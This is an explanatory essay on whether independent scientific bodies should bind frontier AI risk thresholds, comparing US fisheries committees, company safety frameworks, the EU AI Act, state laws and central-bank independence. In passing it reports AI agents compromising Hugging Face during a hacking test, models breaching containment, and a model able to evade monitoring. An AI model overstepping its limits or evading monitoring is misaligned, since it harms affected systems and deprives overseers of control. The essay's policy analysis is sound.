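# Should independent scientific bodies hold binding authority over frontier AI risk thresholds?

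## What a threshold is and what it means for a panel's number to bind

Eight regional councils write the fishing rules for United States federal waters. Their members include fisheries officials and people from the commercial and recreational fishing industries. Each council appoints a panel of scientists, called its Scientific and Statistical Committee. The U.S. Code's *Regional Fishery Management Councils* section bars a council from setting a yearly catch limit higher than its committee recommends.

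In September 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, had to decide whether its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could replace the rare experts whom a group would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had written that threshold itself. It tested the model, concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the threshold, and released it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and one designated member of staff make the final decision in such cases.

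Some people want a scientific body outside the companies to have the kind of authority over AI that the fisheries committees have over catches. Whether that is a good idea depends heavily on what the body would decide and how binding its decisions would be, and proposals are often vague about both.

### Thresholds for AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones in existence, so a rule written for "frontier AI" covers a different set of systems each year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. In November 2026, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, described Claude Mythos 5.2 as the most powerful model in the world.

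A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous. In one such test of Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, participants used the model to work through a research scenario on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the older Claude Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 people on the bacteriophage scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. It isn't clear from the scores alone whether that is a lot of help. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would have reached it.

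A risk threshold, one of the two main kinds of threshold, sets how much risk is too much, as a probability and a severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure a century. For AI, they sketch a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X and Y.

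A capability threshold is a level of ability at which specified safeguards or a halt are required. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon with consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. The definition does not include the probability that anyone will try.

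Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled of the two, because harm is what society cares about, and capability thresholds the more usable, because testers can measure an ability much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They propose working from risk to capability. Somebody fixes the acceptable risk, analysts map the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and from that map they read off the ability at which the estimated risk would pass the acceptable level. Skipping the probabilities has a cost. A model might be able to help with an attack and still add little danger, if few people with the motive have access to it or if defences have improved, and a threshold set on ability alone can then be stricter than the risk warrants. (Regulators also use compute thresholds, which count the operations used to train a model. Koessler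 and colleagues treat these only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.)

### Terms from fisheries

Fisheries scientists have their own terms for a similar problem. A stock assessment is a statistical estimate of a fish population's size and how heavily people fish it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ending Overfishing and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters*, an assessment uses fishery records, such as the weight and ages of the catch landed and the effort spent catching it, and biological data, such as growth rates, natural deaths and the number of eggs a fish produces.

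Overfishing means catching fish faster than the population can sustain. *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*, from the federal agency NOAA Fisheries, ties the overfishing threshold to the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that a stock can provide over the long term under existing conditions. A stock is "overfished" when its population is already too small. The difference matters for judging results because a council can end overfishing by cutting the catch, but whether an overfished stock then recovers also depends on water temperature, food and predators, which no council controls.

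### The four parts of a threshold decision

"Setting the threshold" covers four separate decisions: how much risk is acceptable, what to measure, what the measurement shows, and what must happen as a result. The table lists these decisions for a US fishery and for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold.

| Part of the decision | US fishery | Novel-weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Congress requires councils to end overfishing | Attackers should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
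| Measure | The yearly catch, compared with the maximum sustainable yield | Whether the model can substitute for a leading weapons specialist |
| Finding | A stock assessment, then the scientific committee's recommended maximum catch | Test results, then the company's judgement that the model has or has not reached the threshold |
| Response | The council keeps its catch limit at or below the recommendation and sets seasons, gear rules and bag limits to match | The company applies stronger protections against misuse |

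Experiments can't determine how much risk is acceptable. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Neither figure came from an experiment, and anyone who sets such a line for AI has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how to treat uncertainty about all of these.

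The choice of measure can decide the outcome just as surely. Anthropic has a second capability threshold for AI that automates AI research, which a model can reach by helping to double the rate of progress. After readers pointed out that an earlier wording was ambiguous, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. The company's illustration starts from a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce a gain anywhere near that large. The same evidence could therefore put a model over the threshold on one reading and well under it on the other.

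The finding also involves a good deal of judgement, though people tend to picture it as purely scientific. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers observed that most of Anthropic's conclusion depended on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that it needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that another model had crossed its AI-research threshold. Fisheries scientists face a similar difficulty. NOAA Fisheries explains that a scientific committee recommends a catch below the estimated overfishing limit to allow for scientific uncertainty. How far below depends partly on the fish and partly on how much risk to run, so the finding and the choice of acceptable risk are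 not fully separate.

The response to reaching a threshold can range from a phone call to a halt. Koessler and colleagues list telling the board, running more tests, and notifying a regulator that can veto the release or must approve it.

A body could hold binding authority over any one of these parts without the others, and much of the disagreement about scientific authority over AI arises because people don't say which part they mean. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, which is a claim about acceptable risk. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties determine which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their safety arguments are adequate, which is mostly a claim about the finding. Someone could quote both in support of "binding outside oversight", but the two would require different institutions.

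The objections divide in the same way. The objection that scientists have no mandate to decide what dangers the public should tolerate is strong against a panel that sets the acceptable risk, but hardly applies to one that only certifies test results. The objection that today's evaluations are too crude to carry legal weight applies mainly to the panel that certifies results. The US scientific committees have binding authority mainly over the finding. They do not decide whether the country should tolerate overfishing, and they do not choose the fishing seasons or gear.

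### From advice to a binding limit

Authority also varies in strength. An advisory number is a recommendation that the decision-maker may legally set aside without giving a reason. It can still influence the decision, since publicly ignoring one's own scientists is uncomfortable.

Under a comply-or-explain rule, the decision-maker may depart from the advice only if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic has a roughly similar rule for its safeguards. Once it has described them in a published risk report, it will either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy deviations. Unlike a full comply-or-explain rule, this one holds the company to its own description rather than to someone else's advice.

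A default with an override is stronger still. The panel's number holds unless a named official or body sets it aside, for example a minister who signs a public order that lapses after ninety days. A body that wants a higher number must therefore persuade whoever holds the override, whereas under comply or explain it can give itself permission.

A binding limit is a number set by one body that another body may not lawfully exceed. Under the fisheries rule, for example, a council may be more cautious than its scientists and set a lower catch limit than they recommend, but it may not set a higher one. NOAA Fisheries notes that councils often set the limit exactly at the recommended figure.

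One institution can occupy several of these positions at once, so whether a panel is "binding" needs a separate answer for each of its outputs. The section of the U.S. Code that caps the catch also describes the decisions and recommendations of a council's committees as "advisory in nature", in an older sentence that Congress kept when it added the cap in its 2006 amendments. A council can therefore ignore its scientific committee's advice on habitat or on the economic effects of a fishing rule, but when the same scientists recommend a maximum catch, they set a ceiling.

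Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for a strict rule. They were more willing to rely on capability thresholds. They also recognized that a company that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself, with a finished model waiting for release, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate, so anyone who makes a threshold more binding should expect more effort to go into changing the estimate.

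### What "independent" covers

Independence also has at least five parts: who appoints the members, who can remove them, who funds the panel, who controls the data and who sets the agenda. A panel can be strong on some of these and weak on others, as the US scientific committees are.

Each council appoints the members of the committee that constrains it, though Congress limited its choice to government employees, academics and other independent experts, all with strong scientific or technical credentials. Council members whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints serve three-year terms, and the Secretary may remove them only for cause. The section gives the committee's scientists no equivalent protection. It helps that the council doesn't fund the committee. The Secretary pays the committee's expenses, plus a stipend for members without a federal or state fisheries job, if Congress has appropriated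 the funds.

Under the conflict-of-interest rules, an appointed council member must disclose financial interests in the fishery and sit out any vote that would disproportionately benefit them. The scientists must make the same disclosures, but the section does not bar them from voting.

Anthropic selects the outside reviewers of its risk reports, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's own structure. It excludes organisations with a financial stake in Anthropic, and individuals with a stake or close personal ties there. These conflict-of-interest rules are in some respects tighter than those Congress wrote for the fisheries committees. However, the reviewers have no power to bind the company, because they only publish a commentary and Anthropic makes the decision.

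When a panel's authority covers the finding, control of data may matter more than appointment or pay. Fisheries scientists depend on federal and state statistics and on records of what boats land, so some of their evidence comes from the industry they limit, but they also have biological data to compare it with. A reviewer of an AI company starts from a report that the company's staff drafted about a model the company holds. Anthropic promises reviewers a version with only legally necessary redactions, but its staff will already have chosen much of the evidence in it.

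The easiest part of a panel's authority to overlook is who sets its agenda. Congress wrote the fisheries committees' core questions into law, including the recommended maximum catch and the prevention of overfishing, so a council cannot avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Its own officers and oversight bodies judge whether those conditions hold. The Trust can request a review at other times, but the reviewers cannot start one themselves.

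## Finding out who sets frontier AI thresholds now

As of December 2026, the companies that build frontier AI set most of its risk thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed one. Governments can demand information and, in the European Union, fine a company that refuses to withdraw a dangerous model. The main public scientific bodies, in Britain, the EU and the United Nations, test, warn and advise, but none can set a binding threshold.

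| | Who writes the threshold | Who measures | Who decides that a model has reached it | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, plus outside testers | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic's framework | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff; outside reviewers comment on some reports | The chief executive and one designated member of staff | Anthropic |
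| EU AI Act | EU legislators; the European Commission can amend the figure | Developers; the Commission can run its own evaluations | The Commission | The Commission, within the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer | The developer (the state can fine it for breaking the law) |

### Company frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI, with thresholds called High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

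OpenAI also picks the tests and the pass marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this process for a model the company released in September. One of the four tests for the High threshold in biology has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. A human expert at the 80th percentile scores about 31%, so OpenAI made that the pass mark, and Astra scored 56%. Astra beat the mark on three of the four tests, though on one of them only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and the company classed it as High. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI replaced two old tests with three new ones that use unpublished laboratory data. Astra did not reach the mark on any of the new tests. These tests may well be better, but an outsider who doubted the result would have to dispute the definition, the tests and the marks, since OpenAI chose all three.

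Similarly, the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and leaves councils inside Google to approve the response.

A company can rewrite its own framework without outside approval, whereas a fishery council that objected to its scientists' cap would have to persuade Congress to change the law. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the change in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

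Limits that a company sets for itself can still slow its work. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later models.

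Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. It also reports that METR, an outside nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, had found earlier in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic, however, chose how many days to wait. Amodei said that the number may grow and that the training delay will continue if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory, but Anthropic will decide whether to raise the number and whether the progress is satisfactory.

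### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. Under the company's framework, a model gets that rating if it can find and build working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one deliberately strengthened against attack. The framework does not put a number on "many". A model also gets the rating if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

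On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it was used as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies on testing. It had also halted some frontier training for two weeks that summer, after AI agents running a hacking test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved.

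OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Experts at OpenAI then had Astra attack real software, supervising for safety but giving no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. The experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

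Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI systems for hacking ability, got a more mixed result. It had Astra attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

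OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on the word "hardened." Irregular's results alone could have supported an argument that Astra fell short of Critical, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to make that argument because it had a product waiting for release. It chose the stricter rating anyway. That choice is relevant to concerns about companies assessing their own models, although a single decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do when a strict rating would hurt it more.

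This rating did not prevent Astra's release. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development and before launch, and the company decides whether they are sufficient. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, its leadership judged the protections sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. The protections included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can interrupt suspicious activity, and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In deciding that Astra was safe enough to release despite its hacking abilities and this weakness, OpenAI's leaders were partly judging how much risk is acceptable.

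Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, contributed to the September assessment. It found that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring. But the institute had too little time to complete its tests of the model acting as an agent, and it made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a later and larger test, in which models attacked a simulated company network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, called Zero Energy, which had no weak route for models to find, unlike the institute's earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*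 (Constantin, 2026), the median successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The institute said that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results may not fully carry over to a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended. But the institute believes that the models can probably do more than the results show.

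The institute published its finding 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and about two weeks after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. It had tested the newer model before release, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. But OpenAI made the classification and chose the response, and the institute's public finding came later, as confirmation.

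A panel with binding authority over the finding would have had to work much faster than the five months it took to design, build and secure Zero Energy. Its makers expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the first Astra models they tried on it succeeded. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating, and about eleven weeks to go from GPT-6 Astra to its successor.

### Public bodies in Britain, the EU and the United Nations

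*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the AI Security Institute, which published it, as a research organisation within Britain's science department. The institute does not regulate. It can tell a company, the government and the public that a model is dangerous, but they decide what to do next. A company therefore has less reason to fight the institute's findings than it would if they triggered a ban, which may help the institute get early access to models. However, the company can also carry on as planned after a warning.

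The EU comes closer to the fisheries arrangement, because it has a scientific panel with a defined legal role and a regulator that must at least consider what the panel reports. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI. It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for stricter treatment. The Commission, not the panel, then decides whether to investigate and what action to take. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

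The panel also does not control the Act's best-known threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations used in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities, so its developer faces extra duties. The Commission may change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The panel may warn the Commission about a model below the threshold, but the Commission decides whether to designate that model for the same duties.

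The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity, and they first met in person on 23 November. Before that meeting, panel members had supplied some of the questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the incidents affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The panel's questions therefore reached the companies with a regulator's backing, which scientists on the American fisheries committees might also want for their own.

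At the November meeting, the panel's members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission also invited them to propose topics to discuss with the AI Office. So the panel has some say over its agenda, although it had not settled much of its programme by then.

The United Nations also has a scientific panel, but it has less power over any particular model because it doesn't regulate developers or apply thresholds. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 with 40 members, who are to produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence each year. Their work could help governments agree on what AI can do.

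### State laws and the White House accord

In the United States, the states have led. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but leaves the thresholds themselves to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The report presents this as a way to gather evidence for stronger policies later, when regulating too early might entrench bad rules and waiting might leave people exposed.

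That is a reasonable case for a first law, and supporters of a binding panel should take it seriously. If regulators don't yet know which measurements predict harm, writing a number into law may only commit them to a bad measurement. But verification has limited value when the company wrote the standard. An inspector might find that a developer followed its framework exactly and still think the framework far too lax.

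New York and Illinois have followed California. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 New York will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could catch it breaking its own rules, which outsiders can't easily do now. Independent auditors would therefore have more influence over whether a developer is found to have followed its rules, but the developer would still set the threshold.

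At the federal level, AI chief executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. These evaluators might see a problem months before a tester working outside the company does. Because the accord is voluntary, the company decides whether to act on what they report.

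### Proposals for government power

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to "block or deter" releases that carry a serious danger of catastrophe, but also warned against overly broad regulatory power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

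In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to slow the frontier as a whole. According to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, under this plan government agencies or testers they license would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Government could then block a training run as well as a release. The power to block training would be important because someone can steal a model or lose control of it before its release.

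The plan also includes a threshold. In September Amodei suggested two ways to slow frontier AI development: limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds, run by a qualified agency, because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap on computing would slow careful and careless developers alike. Parekh thinks the result would be close to a licence to train. An agency that both interpreted the tests and blocked the models would combine two jobs that US fisheries law divides between the scientific committee and the council.

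The waiting period is simpler. A company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A regulator could enforce that without a precise estimate of the danger, but someone would have to define which models count. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, has the same difficulty. It defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above "a specified capability level" are developed within a jurisdiction, so someone would have to specify the level and certify that a model had reached it.

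OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a rival proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers would raise only after proving their safeguards. Parekh observes that they specify no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Without an enforcer, it is hard to see how a company that disagreed with a limit would be bound by it.

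David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could probably afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants the industry regulated but objects to letting Amodei design the regulation, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Letting the leading company write the thresholds would add to both Sacks's worry that the rules will favour the leader and Mowshowitz's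 worry that they will be too weak.

In Britain, a House of Commons committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 18 November 2026) that decisions about risk should rest with a government accountable to Parliament. That would rule out a panel that set the acceptable risk, but not one that only certified test results.

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified external experts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also want UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. Crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting, and governments would still have to agree, perhaps within weeks, on what to do about a model in a country that had not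 signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and the companies in this section have their headquarters in two of those countries.

Some researchers would give technical bodies the power to stop development. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a treaty with a computing threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The institutes would have more power than the fisheries committees because they would decide how much risk is acceptable as well as interpret the test results. But they would not necessarily be independent. Britain's institute is part of a government department, so a minister might be able to change its conclusions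 without formally overriding them.

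## Deciding which questions to give the scientists

Before a legislature gives a panel binding authority, it has to decide which questions the panel will answer. Economists, writing mainly about central banks, have argued for giving some decisions to officials whom politicians can't overrule. The opposing argument is that accepting a risk on the public's behalf is a value choice, and scientific training gives nobody a special right to make it.

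### Why a government might tie its own hands

People often defend independent bodies by pointing out that politicians are short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a government that cares about the long run, agrees on its goals and understands its policies can do worse by choosing the best action each time than by following a rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But people can see that once the houses are up, the government's best option will be to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. Protecting the houses is sensible once they exist, but the government would have done better with a law against building on the plain. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that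 the best plan today includes a promise that it will be better to break later.

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment equals its natural rate plus a constant times the gap between expected and actual inflation. A government can therefore push unemployment below the natural rate only by producing more inflation than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the natural rate is 5%, that each point of surprise inflation cuts unemployment by one point, and that society's loss is inflation squared plus four times unemployment.

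- If people expect zero inflation and get it, the loss is 0 + 20 = 20.
- If people expect zero, the government does best by producing 2%. Unemployment falls to 3%, and the loss is 4 + 12 = 16.
- People who understand this will expect 2%. Unemployment then stays at 5%, and the loss is 4 + 20 = 24.
- If the government now returns to zero while people still expect 2%, unemployment rises to 7% and the loss is 28.

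So the government ends up at 24, although it could have had 20 if people had believed its promise. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even when each policymaker weighs the whole future, because none has a reason to consider how people's earlier choices depended on what they expected the policymaker to decide.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested, as a remedy, appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example above, a banker who gives inflation twice the weight society does would choose 1%, and society's loss would fall from 24 to 21. But after a large supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, this banker would let employment swing more than society would like. The ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Someone designing an AI panel could conclude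 that its members should perhaps be more cautious than the public, but that a limit nobody can ever relax may be too rigid.

The flood plain has a fairly close parallel in AI. Suppose a regulator announces that it will block any model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. A developer spends heavily on training such a model and neglects the safeguards. By then the money is spent, customers are waiting and a foreign rival is about to release something similar, so the regulator may reasonably decide that approval with a few conditions is the best remaining choice. A developer that expects this will invest less in safeguards from the start. A binding limit would have most of its effect before training began, because the developer would expect a model without matching safeguards to be blocked.

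The argument is weaker if developers don't plan around the regulator's likely leniency. A binding limit might still help a regulator resist lobbying when a decision is due, but so might a milder remedy, such as a duty to publish reasons. Time inconsistency also doesn't settle who should decide. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), point out that it is common in tax and spending decisions, yet societies seem reluctant to give those decisions to independent officials.

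### The evidence from central banks

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without visibly lower growth or higher unemployment. This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, and central bank independence isn't assigned to countries at random. German voters, for example, remembered hyperinflation and might have punished a government that tolerated rising prices even if the Bundesbank had not been independent. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where the financial industry strongly opposes inflation, it secures both an independent bank and low inflation. In 1997, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they allowed for other factors, such as openness to trade.

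Looking at a change within one country avoids some of this problem. When the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, the long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices fell soon afterwards. Britain's voters and banks had not changed overnight, so investors apparently thought the new arrangement mattered. But they may also have been reacting to what the decision revealed about the new government.

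Legal independence also doesn't guarantee independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that in developing countries, a central bank's legal independence had little relationship with inflation, but inflation was higher where governors were replaced frequently. More recently, Carola Binder estimated that about a tenth of central banks face political pressure on average, and that this pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

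In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues use an economic model to calculate that welfare is much lower when a central bank can't commit itself than when it keeps to an inflation target. The calculation assumes the commitment problem exists and measures its size, so it can't show that a law making the bank independent would solve the problem.

This evidence gives only limited support to an independent AI panel. Independence probably helps where politicians respect it and a sizeable part of the public wants the result. A central bank also gets a new inflation figure every month, so it and its critics can learn within a few years whether it is failing. A panel that guards against rare catastrophes might be far too lax for a decade without anyone finding out.

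### Questions that science can state but not answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described this difficulty in *Science and Trans-Science* in 1972. He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask in the language of science but that science can't answer.

His first example is the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setters then accepted, should raise the rate by half a percent. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to check this directly with 95% confidence.

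The probability of a very unlikely accident is just as hard to check. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by multiplying the failure rates of components, and got about 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. A direct test would require running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

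Weinberg also counted value judgements as trans-scientific, so the term covers two rather different kinds of question. A letter replying to him in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed separating questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. This correction is useful for AI because better tests may one day show whether a model can replace a leading weapons specialist, but no test will show how many deaths are worth risking for faster medical research.

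Weinberg thought that when scientists are asked a trans-scientific question, their most important job is to say where the science ends, and that they often failed at it. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to admit that the question was unresolvable. He wanted scientists to settle what they could by their usual methods, then leave the rest to politics or to formal hearings in which opponents could cross-examine each other.

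Weinberg also defended public involvement, although he complained that it could spread confusion and even panic. American reactors had containment shells when Soviet pressurised-water reactors did not. Soviet engineers insisted that the kind of accident a shell was meant to contain was not credible, although the Soviet Union later added shells to its newer reactors. Weinberg partly credited public debate for the American emphasis on safety. If he was right, letting specialists decide how much risk is acceptable may sometimes produce less caution than the public wants.

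### Separating the estimate from the decision

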